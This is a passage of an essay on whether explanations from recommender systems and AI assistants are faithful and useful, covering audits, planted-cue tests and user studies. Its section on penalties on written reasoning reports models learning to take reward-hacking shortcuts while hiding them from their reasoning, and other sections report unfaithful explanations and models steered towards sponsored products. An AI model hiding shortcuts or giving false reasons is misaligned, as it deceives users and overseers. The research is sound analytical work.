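Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, give two arguments for holding machines to a stricter standard of transparency than people. The first concerns Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max that crashed, killing 189 people, after an automatic system pushed its nose down. From the intentional stance, one could say that the system "believed" the nose was too high, but this leaves out that it relied heavily on a single sensor, which had failed. Investigators need to know how such a system works, and engineers can then change its design, which nobody can do with a judge's brain. The second argument is that people's greater control over algorithms makes them more responsible for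 what algorithms do, which justifies asking for more transparency.

They are right about aircraft, but the argument applies mainly to people who build and inspect machines. The pilots could have used a much shorter explanation, that the system was acting on a faulty reading. Engineers at a streaming service may need a full account of its ranking model to find out why it keeps recommending horror films to children, but that doesn't mean Marta needs one to choose a film.

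Their second argument is more troublesome for Zerilli and his colleagues. Günther and Kasirzadeh imagine a neural network that detects dogs in pictures from the colours of 1,200 pixels. One of its decisive features is a number it gets by raising one pixel's value to the seventh power, dividing by the cube of another, and multiplying by a third value and the cube root of a fourth. No one can say what the system "believes" about the dog when this number is high. Günther and Kasirzadeh call such a system a proper black box. A simpler explanation might put the feature into words, but nobody could check that the words were faithful to it. They conclude that people have to explain how the system works instead.

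The two-number film system has the same problem, even though it is simple enough to work out by hand. If Marta read an account of how it works, she would learn about multiplication but nothing about the film. So although the argument shows that some systems cannot give the everyday reasons that Zerilli and his colleagues have in mind, a technical account is not a substitute for those reasons when someone is choosing a film. Marta would have to rely on the system's record or use a different system.

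Uwe Peters identifies another difference between people and machines in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*. When people give a reason for a decision, they tend to hold themselves to it. A recruiter who says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience will face criticism if she then hires someone with none. She therefore has an incentive to make experience count in later decisions, even if it wasn't why she rejected the first applicant.

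Peters supports this with follow-ups to the choice-blindness experiments. When participants chose again between the same two faces, they tended to pick the one they had mistakenly defended. In a study of political attitudes by Strandberg and colleagues, opinions that people had adopted this way lasted at least a week, especially if they had given reasons for them.

These results are a little disturbing, since the experimenter seems to have changed what people thought by tricking them. But they suggest that people's stated reasons are a guide to what they will do next. If a friend recommends a film because it is short, and then recommends one that lasts four hours, one can ask her why. Unlike a person's stated reasons, an explanation from LIME has no influence on the system it describes. Peters notes that making the complex model follow the simpler explanation would usually defeat the purpose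 of using it. He also acknowledges that he knows of no study comparing how well the two kinds of explanation predict later decisions.

Peters compares a single person with a single system, but people run the companies that make recommendations, and those people can make commitments. If a streaming service announced that it ranked films by how likely viewers were to finish them, its managers would have a reason to tell users before switching to ranking by advertising revenue. Disclosing what a system maximises has this advantage because people can hold a company to a general statement more easily than to millions of automatic captions.

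### Whether the captions are true

Users can rarely tell whether the caption explaining a recommendation is true, but researchers have tested some of these captions. TikTok introduced a feature that shows people why it recommended a video. Pixel Envy's *TikTok to Begin Showing Users Why a Video Was Recommended to Them*, which quotes the company's announcement, called the feature a good but limited step.

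Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, used automated accounts to collect a large number of TikTok's explanations for its recommendations. Because they controlled the accounts, they knew everything each one had done on TikTok. Many of the explanations did not match what the accounts had done. One account had never commented on anything, but TikTok gave it the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34 per cent of the videos it recommended.

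There may be more false explanations than this test could detect. If an account has commented on cooking videos, "You commented on similar videos" will fit its behaviour whenever that explanation appears under a recipe video. But TikTok might have picked the video for another reason, such as how long the account had watched the previous one. Comparing explanations with an account's behaviour can expose some false ones, but it cannot confirm that the rest give the actual reasons.

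Mousavi and colleagues also found that some generic reasons appeared in every explanation, such as "This video is popular in your country". These may well be true, but they don't explain why TikTok showed someone one popular video and not another. They would fail the test that Zerilli and his colleagues take from everyday explanations, which usually address why one thing happened rather than another.

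The figures may be out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that audits of the platform are hard to reproduce and that their findings hold only for a short time. The 34 per cent figure is therefore better evidence that a large platform can publish false explanations than that TikTok still does.

Later audits have examined controls more than captions. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), an audit of TikTok's mobile app, describes users' complaints that the "Not Interested" button does not stop the feed from recommending more of the same content. If the complaints are justified, the button's name misleads people about what it does.

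Official audits in the European Union, where platforms must disclose the main parameters of their recommenders, have not always been more thorough. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) compares how auditors from the accounting firm EY checked the options that platforms give users. At YouTube, the auditors compared recommendations before and after changing the settings and concluded that the settings had an effect. At Facebook and Instagram, they reported that the option to change settings existed and was easy to find, which doesn't show that changing the settings had any effect.

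The method used at YouTube would also work for testing captions. An auditor could take an account with the caption "Because you watched *Anatomy of a Fall*", remove that film from its history, and see whether the Danish drama stays where it was. If it does, the caption is probably false, or at least leaves out something else that was enough to put the drama there. If the drama drops down the list, the film in the caption was a real cause of the recommendation, though Marta would still have to work out what the two films have in common.

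## Assistants that can be asked for their reasons

When Marta reads "Because you watched *Anatomy of a Fall*", she can't ask what the two films have in common or why the service didn't suggest a comedy instead, so she has to guess. She could ask a bookseller similar questions about a recommended novel. Heinrichs and Knell (2021) thought this difference explained some of people's unease about recommender systems. Assistants based on language models now answer follow-up questions, so the difference may have disappeared, unless the reasons they give have little to do with what they recommend.

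### The bookseller and the thermometer

Heinrichs and Knell start from a remark by the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. He wrote in 1956 that when we call something knowledge, we place it in the "logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say, rather than describe what is going on inside a person. Robert Brandom later developed this into a theory that making a claim is a move in a game of giving and asking for reasons.

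In Heinrichs and Knell's example, Alice tells Bob that it will rain this afternoon. This commits her to giving reasons if asked. When Bob is doubtful, she mentions the forecast and then a satellite picture of approaching clouds. She also entitles Bob to use her claim in his own reasoning. He can suggest to Carol that they cancel the barbecue, and if Carol asks how he knows it will rain, he can refer her to Alice.

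An online bookshop's recommendation looks like a similar claim, roughly "you will like this book". People even treat it as one, since "Amazon recommended it to me" is a normal answer to "How do you know you will like it?" But Carol cannot take her doubts to Amazon's software as she could to Alice. A customer can ask a bookseller for more details and come back to discuss the book after reading it. The software produces what sounds like a claim, but with no commitment to defend it. Heinrichs and Knell compare such systems to aliens who have moved into the space of reasons without following its rules.

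Heinrichs and Knell conclude that the systems were never really in that space, because they are tools. People say that "the thermometer says" it is 21.8 degrees, but nobody believes that the thermometer has made a claim. Recommenders are easier to mistake for something that makes claims, because they are so complex and pick up patterns that people cannot. Their other example is a dog that barks when a stranger approaches the house. Its owner may well lock the door, but does not hold the dog to account for a false alarm.

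If the system is only a tool, its user has to give the reasons. Suppose a diagnostic system indicates that a patient has a disease with no obvious symptoms. The doctor can cite this as evidence, just as she might cite the patient's temperature, but hardly anyone can check the system's output the way she can check a thermometer. Heinrichs and Knell argue that an opaque tool therefore leaves her unable to meet her commitment to give reasons, and that if doctors have to rely on a system blindly, perhaps they should not count its output as evidence.

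This goes too far. Heinrichs and Knell make an exception, in brackets, for statistics from past use. But a doctor with good statistics is not relying on the system blindly and can give them as a reason. She still cannot tell the patient what the system detected in his case, which he may want to know if he suspects an old injury caused an error.

### Whether an assistant can play the game

Heinrichs and Knell allowed that machines might one day undertake commitments. Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, argues that the extreme complexity of neural networks does not prevent systems built on them from being rational agents. He thinks any system that can take part in Brandom's game of giving and asking for reasons belongs in the space of reasons.

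He seems to be right about complexity, because brains are complex too and Bob doesn't need to know how Alice's works. Whether current assistants can play the game depends on what playing it involves. An assistant that recommends a novel can explain why, compare it with another, and suggest something shorter if the customer objects to reading 900 pages. It may do this as well as many booksellers, and Brandom might accept that as enough. Heinrichs and Knell note that he considers the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, quite appropriate here, though they disagree.

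But people who make claims also have to answer for them. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, draw on Brandom to argue that asserting something is an action, so only someone who can be held responsible for their actions can assert anything. They use his example of a parrot that squawks "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. A listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, but the parrot has not told the listener anything. Sparrow and Flenady think AI outputs are like the squawks, and justify a belief only if a person vouches for them.

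Neither example fits a current assistant very well. Unlike the parrot, an assistant can work out what follows from a claim, and unlike the child, it may act on the claim, for instance by booking a table at the restaurant it has just praised. But this doesn't refute Sparrow and Flenady's main argument. A bookseller who recommends a dreadful novel may be embarrassed, lose a customer and take more care next time. An assistant can apologise fluently without any of these consequences, and admitting a mistake to one customer need not change what it tells the next.

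Mohiz Muhammad tested a large language model's explanation against Brandom's standard by stipulating a finding that conflicted with one of the explanation's premises. The model stayed coherent and could discuss revising its position, but in Muhammad's judgment it did not "cleanly own withdrawals". *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes a similar division of labour, in which models generate possible moves in the game of giving and asking for reasons, and people decide what standing those moves have.

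Marchettoni is probably right that nothing about neural networks prevents them from giving and asking for reasons, and his critics are probably right that current assistants leave part of this to people. This matters less for Marta than either side suggests. If an assistant tells her that a film has long unbroken takes, she can check the trailer. She could then make the long takes her own reason for watching the film, even if the assistant didn't understand what it told her.

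The dispute matters more for claims that she cannot check, because she needs someone to answer for them. Sparrow and Flenady think that answering a challenge with "the machine said so" is an excuse, not a justification. However, they accept that a person with a record of sound judgment may vouch for a system after observing that it is reliable, even without being able to explain how it works.

Marchettoni concludes that the place of AI in the space of reasons reopens the debate about transparency. One possible explanation is that someone can give reasons that are not their own. A bookseller may praise a novel's plot when she is really recommending it because she has forty unsold copies in the back room. Customers who want to adopt the reasons behind her recommendation would have to hear about the unsold copies, which they won't learn about by discussing the plot with her.

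### Planting a cue

An explanation is faithful if it names what in fact produced the output. Since nobody can simply look this up in a language model, researchers often plant an influence themselves and see whether the model's explanation mentions it. *CRoS* (2026), a paper on making models' written reasoning more faithful, describes a typical version of the test:

1. Choose questions that the model answers correctly.
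2. Ask them again with a cue that favours a wrong answer. One of the cues in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) is that a Stanford professor "really thinks that the answer is C".
3. Keep the questions on which the model switches to the answer in the cue.
4. Count how often its explanation acknowledges the influence of the cue.

Suppose the cue changes 80 out of 200 answers, and the explanation credits the professor in 20 of those cases. The model then scores 25 per cent. In the other 60, it gives some other reason for choosing C, although it had chosen a different answer without the professor's opinion.

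*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) reports similar scores for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cues it had used 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent of the time. Much newer models have replaced both, so these figures are weak evidence of how often a current assistant would mention the professor.

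Scores also depend on what counts as an acknowledgment. *CRoS* requires the explanation to state that the cue influenced the answer. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), which tests commercial models on medical questions, counts any explanation that mentions the cue. If a model wrote that the professor favoured C but that it had reached C independently, it would pass the second test and should fail the first. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model may give different answers and explanations when asked the same question twice. Some of the switches that researchers attribute to a cue may therefore be due to chance.

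Planted cues are also cruder than most of the influences that users would want to know about. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) instead altered details already in the questions, and compared each detail's effect on the model's answers with the effect that the model's explanations implied. Some explanations hid the influence of social bias, and others were misleading about which medical evidence had affected the answer. If Herbert, the personnel manager, asked an assistant why it had ranked April low, he might get a sensible answer about her experience when the real cause was her race.

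Stated reasons can still be informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps a second model predict its answer to a related question. The study measured the share of the second model's errors that the explanation eliminated. For example, an increase in accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent would eliminate a third of the errors. Explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models they eliminated about a third of the errors.

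This is compatible with the less flattering results. A friend who says she chooses restaurants for the food may mostly do so, but never mention that she avoids the one where her former husband works. Her explanation helps people predict where she will want to eat, but they can't learn about her former husband from it.

### Asking why not

People who get a recommendation often want to know what was wrong with the other options. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) tested whether the reasons models give for ruling out an option affect their choices. He gave small open models a question and short profiles of several possible answers, such as films, and asked which one they had ruled out and what its profile lacked. In one case, a model ruled out the silent film *The Hole in the Wall*, saying that its profile didn't mention the director's death.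 When Rastogi added a sentence giving a date of death and asked again, the model switched to that film. Adding an irrelevant sentence of about the same length made no difference.

The overall results were more mixed. With three models and four options, when only one of the two added sentences moved the choice to the rejected option, it was the relevant sentence about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant one. But the difference was not statistically clear with three other models, or when the first three had six options. About 32 per cent of specific complaints were false, because the profile contained the supposedly missing fact.

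A customer could catch that last kind of mistake by reading the profile. To find out whether a true complaint affected the recommendation, they would need a second experiment, which few customers will run while choosing a film. They could try a version of it in conversation, by telling the assistant that the film does have what the assistant said it lacked and seeing whether the recommendation changes. But even an irrelevant sentence sometimes changed the models' choices, so a single change would not be very good evidence that the complaint mattered.

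### Explanations written for recommendations

Some systems use one model to recommend products and generate text to explain the result. *FIRE* (2025) criticises the common practice of training such systems to write something like a customer's review. These reviews are fluent but often don't reflect why the system recommended the product. For example, one system's explanation for an item on Amazon began with "not a big fan of mel gibson", which is an unlikely reason to recommend it.

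*Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* (2025) had more success with RecPIE, a system that learns to write explanations that help predict what people will like. Its explanations scored as well as or better than others on measures of faithfulness, and they resembled the reasons users gave in their own words. This resemblance helps people who want a reason they can adopt, but it is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because an explanation can match a user's reasons without describing what led the system to its recommendation.

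A faithful explanation may also reveal a poor reason. In a case from *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 was asked to recommend a stainless steel pan for deep frying. It first chose one with three-layer construction that was safe in a hotter oven. After the researchers added the labels "Best Seller" and "Amazon's Choice" to another pan, it chose that one and cited the labels, though the pan itself had not changed. A buyer who reads this explanation can reject the recommendation, which would be harder if the labels had influenced the model but it had cited the pan's depth instead.

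### Penalties on written reasoning

A company might try to improve its assistant by penalising it in training whenever its written reasoning mentions something it should not have done. A training run at Google illustrates what can go wrong. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the run in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). To estimate the effect of training on written reasoning, Google analysed an existing small run in which a penalty for reward hacks, shortcuts that earn a model a high score without doing the task properly, also applied to the model's reasoning.

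During training, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent, and the proportion of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26 per cent, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones increased from about 11 to about 46. Over the same period, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, so anyone reading it might have concluded that the problem was going away.

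In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty made the model mention them less. Even with the penalty, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end, and the run was not part of any model that Google released. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports a similar result with a common, more general penalty that discourages a model from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. The models learned to take shortcuts while their written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem.

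Neither experiment involved recommendations, but the same thing could happen with them. Suppose a company found its assistant reasoning that it should favour an advertiser's hotel, and trained it not to write such things. The assistant might still favour the hotel but give a different reason, such as the breakfast.

### Assistants that carry advertising

Advertisers already pay to appear in assistants. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Google extended advertising to its AI-written search summaries on desktop in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. The test reportedly reached annualised revenue of about $100 million within six weeks.

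The companies disclose paid influence mainly by labelling it. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) examined their official documents and found that they were generally cautious, using clearly labelled sponsored units. Perplexity also shows product cards from which American users can buy directly, which the paper classifies as shopping, not sponsorship. Meta's documents do not disclose any paid placement or ranking within Meta AI's answers. Anthropic has promised that Claude will carry no advertisements and that advertisers will not influence its responses.

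*Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) summarises a narrower promise by OpenAI and Microsoft to keep sponsored content separate from ordinary answers and not let it influence them. This is the kind of commitment that Heinrichs and Knell found missing in machines, and people at the two companies can answer for it. It is also more useful to users than a label. *Monetizing Intelligence* notes that people can fail to recognise sponsored recommendations in a chatbot's answer even when they are disclosed. A label also covers only the advertisement, while users mostly want to know about the rest of the answer.

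*The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) describes how a hidden commercial policy could affect which products an assistant mentions and how it describes them. Because the assistant writes in a single voice, this could happen without producing any advertisement to label. The paper proposes that users should be able to tell when payment has materially influenced what a system recommends.

Models seem likely to follow such a policy. *Just Ask for a Table* describes an earlier experiment in which instructions gently steered 23 leading models towards a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. Most of the models recommended the sponsored flight. The researchers wrote the instructions, so the experiment shows what companies could get their assistants to do, not what any company is doing.

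Users may be able to protect themselves with a short request. *Just Ask for a Table* tested adding requests of about thirty tokens, the word fragments that models process, to the user's side of the conversation. The most effective one, which asked for a table, cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open models, and to zero on the two OpenAI models. This makes sense if the steering depends on the user not seeing the two prices side by side.

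### Agents that do the shopping

A shopping agent may buy something before its user has looked at any alternatives. Its choice can also depend on things that neither the user nor the seller would call a reason, such as where a product appears on the page. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested agents that were told to ignore position and judge products by such things as price, ratings and description. Position still influenced their choices, though the instruction's effect varied between agents. Also telling them to prioritize price reduced the effect of position but did not eliminate it.

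Position also influenced the shoppers who chose between identical stockings, and they did not mention it either. An agent told to ignore position is even less likely to mention it in an explanation. Its user might read that the chosen kettle had good ratings and a fair price, which would also be true of the kettle listed below it.

Sellers can exploit such tendencies. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reviews an earlier experiment in which changes to prices, ratings, product order and short persuasive phrases shifted agents' choices greatly and predictably. Its own method is to vary a product's price until the price difference offsets the effect of a cue. If an agent is as likely to buy a kettle with a badge at 38 euros as the same kettle without one at 30, the badge is worth 8 euros to the seller. Users would learn more about the agent from a figure like this than from its explanation of any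 single purchase, because they could compare the figure with what a badge is worth to them.

### When a good reason did not produce the recommendation

Suppose Marta asks an assistant for a flight to Lisbon. It recommends one for 240 euros, saying that the flight leaves at ten in the morning and that she hates getting up early. Both statements are true, but the assistant put the flight first because the airline paid. Another flight leaves at eleven and costs 120 euros.

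If Marta books the expensive flight for its departure time, a reason she endorses played a part in her decision, so the decision is hers on any of the more plausible accounts of autonomy. But she has not adopted the reason behind the recommendation, which was the airline's payment, and she would hardly accept that as a reason of her own.

Jonas was in a similar position when a caption about long takes hid that his service had based its recommendation on his device and bedtime. He lost nothing, since he got the long takes, but Marta loses 120 euros because she thought the departure time made this flight better than the others. On departure time alone, the flight at eleven was at least as good. An assistant that starts from the sponsored flight can almost always find something true to say in its favour, such as the departure time, the legroom or the airport. A good reason from such an assistant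 shows her only that the flight has some merit, as most flights do.

So someone given a good reason that did not produce the recommendation can still choose for a reason of their own, but that reason is not enough for adoption. How much they lose by choosing this way depends on how well they can compare the options themselves. Marta would have saved the money if she had seen a table of flights that included the cheaper one, even if it didn't reveal the sponsorship.

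She cannot find out by asking the assistant whether the payment made a difference, because its answer may be no more faithful than its answers to other questions. The company could find out by running the same requests with the sponsorship removed and counting how often the recommendation changes. Publishing that figure would give users some way to hold OpenAI and Microsoft to their promise.

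## Experiments on people who receive explanations

Marta overpaid for her flight to Lisbon because the assistant's explanation included the departure time but not the airline's payment. A better explanation might have saved her the money. Researchers have run many experiments on whether explanations help. In user studies, they have judged explanations by their effects on trust, satisfaction, understanding and performance, according to Zhang and colleagues.

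An explanation may lead people to accept more recommendations, make them feel more in control, or help them choose things they later judge to be good. Suppose a streaming service recommends 100 films to Marta in a year. Without explanations, she watches 50 of them and is glad she watched 30. With explanations, she watches 70, feels that she is choosing for herself, and is glad she watched 36. The company can report a 40 per cent rise in acceptance, but Marta is glad she watched only six of the 20 extra films. If she would otherwise have found 20 films herself and enjoyed half of them, the explanations have left her with four fewer films that she was glad to watch.

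### Rating a book twice

Mustafa Bilgic and Raymond Mooney (2005), in *Explaining Recommendations*, designed an experiment that separates accepting a recommendation from choosing well. They hid the title and author of a recommended book, showed people only an explanation of why the system had picked it, and asked for a rating. The participants then found out about the book and rated it again. If the first rating is higher than the second, the explanation may help sell the book, but buyers will like it less than they expected.

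Bilgic and Mooney compared three kinds of explanation for book recommendations. One listed words from the book's description that supported the recommendation, and another listed the reader's previously rated books that had most influenced it. The third was a bar chart of the ratings given by readers with similar tastes. People's first ratings of the books were too high when they saw the bar chart and more accurate when they saw either of the other explanations. Five years earlier, Jonathan Herlocker and colleagues had found a chart of this kind to be the most persuasive of 21 ways of explaining a film recommendation.

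This design suits Bartmann's question because it doesn't assume that one choice is correct for everyone. Readers who like slow, sad novels have chosen well if they end up with one, whatever anyone else thinks of it. The result for the bar chart also fits his view, since the chart shows that similar people liked the book but not what they liked about it. But the list of earlier books did help people predict their own opinions, even though it is much like "Because you watched *Anatomy of a Fall*", which he thinks gives no rationale. Presumably they could work out for themselves what the books had in common.

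A good explanation has to make a reader's first ratings rise and fall with her final ones, as well as keep the average gap between them small. Suppose her final ratings of three books are 5, 3 and 1, but an explanation had led her to give all three a 3 at first. The average gap is zero, but the explanation has not helped her tell the books apart.

The experiment had two weaknesses. Because reading whole books would have taken too long, participants only read about each book on Amazon before rating it again, and an Amazon page can make a book seem better than it is. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal and colleagues also point out that Bilgic and Mooney did not compare their explanations with something simpler, such as the book's title or the system's predicted rating. A title might have worked just as well as a list of keywords.

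### Explanations written by language models

Most recent experiments use questions with a known answer, which makes mistakes easier to count. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged the prices of used cars with advice from an AI system that was right 75 per cent of the time. Half also read an explanation in ordinary language. The last row of the table follows from the two rows above it and the system's accuracy.

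| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice when it was right | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Rejected the advice when it was wrong | 40.0% | 37.7% |
| Right overall | 62.4% | 65.4% |

The explanations made people slightly more accurate, though the effect was only just statistically significant. There was no sign that they helped people notice mistakes, and the small fall in the second row may be due to chance.

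Accuracy can rise in this way even if people learn nothing from an explanation and only agree more often. Suppose an explanation makes people *d* percentage points more likely to follow advice, whether the advice is right or wrong, and the advice is right with probability *a*. With two possible answers, their accuracy changes by *d* × (2*a* − 1) percentage points. If *d* is 4, people gain two points when the system is right 75 per cent of the time, gain nothing when it is right half the time, and lose two points when it is right 25 per cent of the time. So the same explanation could help one company's customers and harm another's if the companies' systems differ in accuracy.

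Even with explanations, participants did about ten points worse than if they had followed the system every time. Anyone who cares only about accurate prices would tell them to take the advice without thinking about it. Bartmann would reject that because he cares whether people reason for themselves, but the result shows that people can do worse when they reason for themselves.

Mishra and her colleagues also tested another kind of transparency, in which some participants could see the system's two separate assessments of a car, one based on photographs and the other on specifications. When the two agreed, seeing them raised the share of right advice that participants followed from 70.8 to 80.0 per cent, but lowered the share of wrong advice they rejected from 37.5 to 25.0 per cent. Agreement did not indicate that the advice was right, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the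 system was right equally often whether its two assessments agreed or not. When the assessments disagreed, seeing them made almost no difference. Participants seem to have treated two outputs from the same model as independent evidence.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), explanations did not improve the accuracy of people's predictions. The 320 participants predicted either whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. They all saw a prediction from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that has since been superseded. A quarter saw only the prediction, and the others also got an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. Differences between these four groups accounted for about 1 per cent of the relevant variation in accuracy, which is well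 within what chance could produce.

People followed the model more often when it gave explanations, most clearly with the neutral ones and less with the extremely persuasive ones, whose exaggerated language may have put people off. In an exploratory analysis, people followed wrong predictions more often when they came with an explanation, and this increase was at least as large as for correct predictions. Participants learned after every answer whether it was correct, so they could have noticed that the explanations were not a reliable guide.

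An earlier meta-analysis, published by Schemmer and colleagues in 2022 and cited by Marusich and her colleagues, also found that explanations often do not improve decisions compared with showing the prediction alone. Mishra and her colleagues cite another meta-analysis, of 106 experiments, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. In many of those experiments the AI was the better of the two, so people may still have done better with its help than without it.

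People may still understand a system better after reading an explanation. Marusich and her colleagues describe a study by Martens and colleagues in which language models turned technical explanations into short stories. Readers found the stories more convincing in at least 90 per cent of cases, and their understanding of the model's reasoning tended to improve greatly, but they were no more or less likely to agree with its decisions. If Jonas learns that a service favours long takes and watches the film he would have watched anyway, an experiment that measures only choices will show no effect from the explanation.

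### When explanations help people catch mistakes

In 2020, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations could make people agree with an AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. The three tasks were judging whether beer reviews were positive, judging whether book reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. Each version of each task had about 100 participants. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. On the review tasks, they also paid a bonus for high accuracy that nobody could earn just by copying the AI.

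People judged 82 per cent of the beer reviews correctly on their own, and the AI judged 84 per cent correctly. When people could see the AI's answer and how confident it was, their accuracy was about 89 per cent. When the words that had most influenced the AI were also highlighted, it was 88 per cent. The explanations didn't improve overall accuracy in the other two tasks either. For the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when the AI was wrong.

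With the book reviews, however, the explanations improved accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and his colleagues suggest this was because most of the AI's mistakes about books were easy to spot. Participants who had seen a few obvious mistakes may have become more careful, and the highlighted words may then have shown them where to look. More of these participants also said they mostly ignored the AI.

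This suggests that an explanation helps when people can check it against something they already understand. Marusich and her colleagues mention an experiment at a public art festival in which explanations improved visitors' decisions about picking mushrooms. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites another study in which causal explanations helped people recognise when an AI was wrong. That study also reported that people were more likely to question a decision if its visual and written explanations conflicted. This is hard to reconcile with the used-car experiment, where visible disagreement made no difference, possibly because nobody had told the car buyers what disagreement between the photographs and the specifications meant.

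Mishra and her colleagues think their explanations failed because they described how the system reached its answer but added no evidence about the car. If explanations need such evidence, a caption about long unbroken takes is better than one about similar viewers, because Jonas can check it against the trailer.

People can also catch mistakes without getting reasons. Marusich and colleagues found in 2024 that people made better decisions when they could see how uncertain a prediction was than when they saw only the prediction. Bansal and his colleagues tried combining explanations with information about uncertainty. When their AI was unsure, it showed evidence for its second choice as well as its first. People then followed it less often in the uncertain cases, as the researchers had hoped, but their overall accuracy did not improve, perhaps because doubting an answer was not enough to help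 them find the right one.

The explanations people like best are not always the ones that help them. In the beer task, 53 per cent of participants found expert-written explanations useful, compared with 38 per cent for AI-generated ones, but the two groups were about equally accurate. A company that asked customers to rate its captions would therefore learn which ones they preferred, but not whether the captions helped them.

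### Moral advice with and without reasons

Reasons should matter more when a recommendation depends on values, because people then cannot rely on how often the adviser has been right. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested this by asking 1,269 people whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Each participant first read advice for or against pushing him, with or without an argument. The advice came from ChatGPT or from someone described only as a moral adviser.

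The advice had a large effect. When ChatGPT gave an argument for pushing the stranger, 70 per cent of people thought pushing would be right, compared with 27 per cent when it argued against. When it gave advice without an argument, the figures were 77 and 23 per cent. So the arguments did not make people more likely to follow the advice, and the same was true of advice from the moral adviser. People who followed ChatGPT's advice found it more plausible when it came with an argument, rating it 4.31 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 3.49 without one.

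Krügel and his colleagues suggest that people find moral dilemmas unpleasant and welcome any advice that gets them out of one. That may be right, but the experiment has limits. They ran it in May 2023 with answers ChatGPT had given the previous December, and later versions of ChatGPT no longer took sides on this dilemma. The choice was also imaginary, and participants were paid $1.25 for a five-minute survey. Someone making a real decision, such as whether to move a parent into a care home, would probably pay more attention to an argument.

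The experiment also could not distinguish people who adopted a reason from people who relied on the recommendation. Suppose two people both say that pushing the stranger would be wrong. One read that it is wrong to use a person as a mere tool and agreed, while the other saw only that ChatGPT advised against pushing. Their answers look the same in the results.

In earlier experiments, the same researchers varied what people knew about the adviser (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2022, *Zombies in the Loop?*). They analysed the answers of 1,593 people who imagined choosing between a friend and a stranger. Some imagined being recruiters who thought the stranger was better suited to a job but felt an obligation to the friend. An adviser told participants that favouring the friend was either acceptable or unacceptable. Participants then marked their inclination on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers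 counted anyone on the friend's side of the midpoint as choosing the friend.

| Adviser | Effect of the advice (points out of 100) | Chose the friend when told it was unacceptable | Chose the friend when told it was acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial person | 16.0 | 23% | 43% |
| AI modelled on impartial people | 12.8 | 20% | 34% |
| AI whose basis was unknown | 11.0 | 21% | 32% |
| AI modelled on convicted criminals | 17.5 | 15% | 36% |
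| Convicted criminal | 1.6 | 28% | 27% |

People ignored moral advice from a convicted criminal but followed it when it came from an AI that imitated convicted criminals. The researchers tested the AI before the human criminal instead of assigning people to the two at random, so differences between the participants may explain part of the contrast. But the AI's advice did influence people even though they knew whom it imitated, which should have made them suspicious.

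This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that disclosure will protect people from bad advice. But the participants learned only whose judgments the AI imitated, not what the criminals thought about friendship or fairness. They might have reacted differently if they had read in the AI's advice that one should always favour a friend who can return the favour.

### Feeling in control

Feeling in control is harder to measure than accuracy, and researchers have mostly studied it indirectly. After the friend-and-stranger experiments, Krügel and colleagues asked people whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice. About three-quarters said yes, but more than half thought most other participants would have judged differently. Krügel and colleagues see a risk that people will keep believing their decisions are their own while largely taking them from machines.

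Despite these figures, most people could have been right that they would have decided the same way without the advice. With the AI modelled on impartial people, 20 per cent chose the friend after one kind of advice and 34 per cent after the other. If 27 per cent would have done so with no advice, each kind of advice needed to change only 7 decisions in 100 to produce this result. About a quarter of participants said they would have judged differently, which is more than enough to account for it. The advice may have changed more minds than the totals show, since some people could have moved in opposite directions and others may have shifted without crossing the midpoint.

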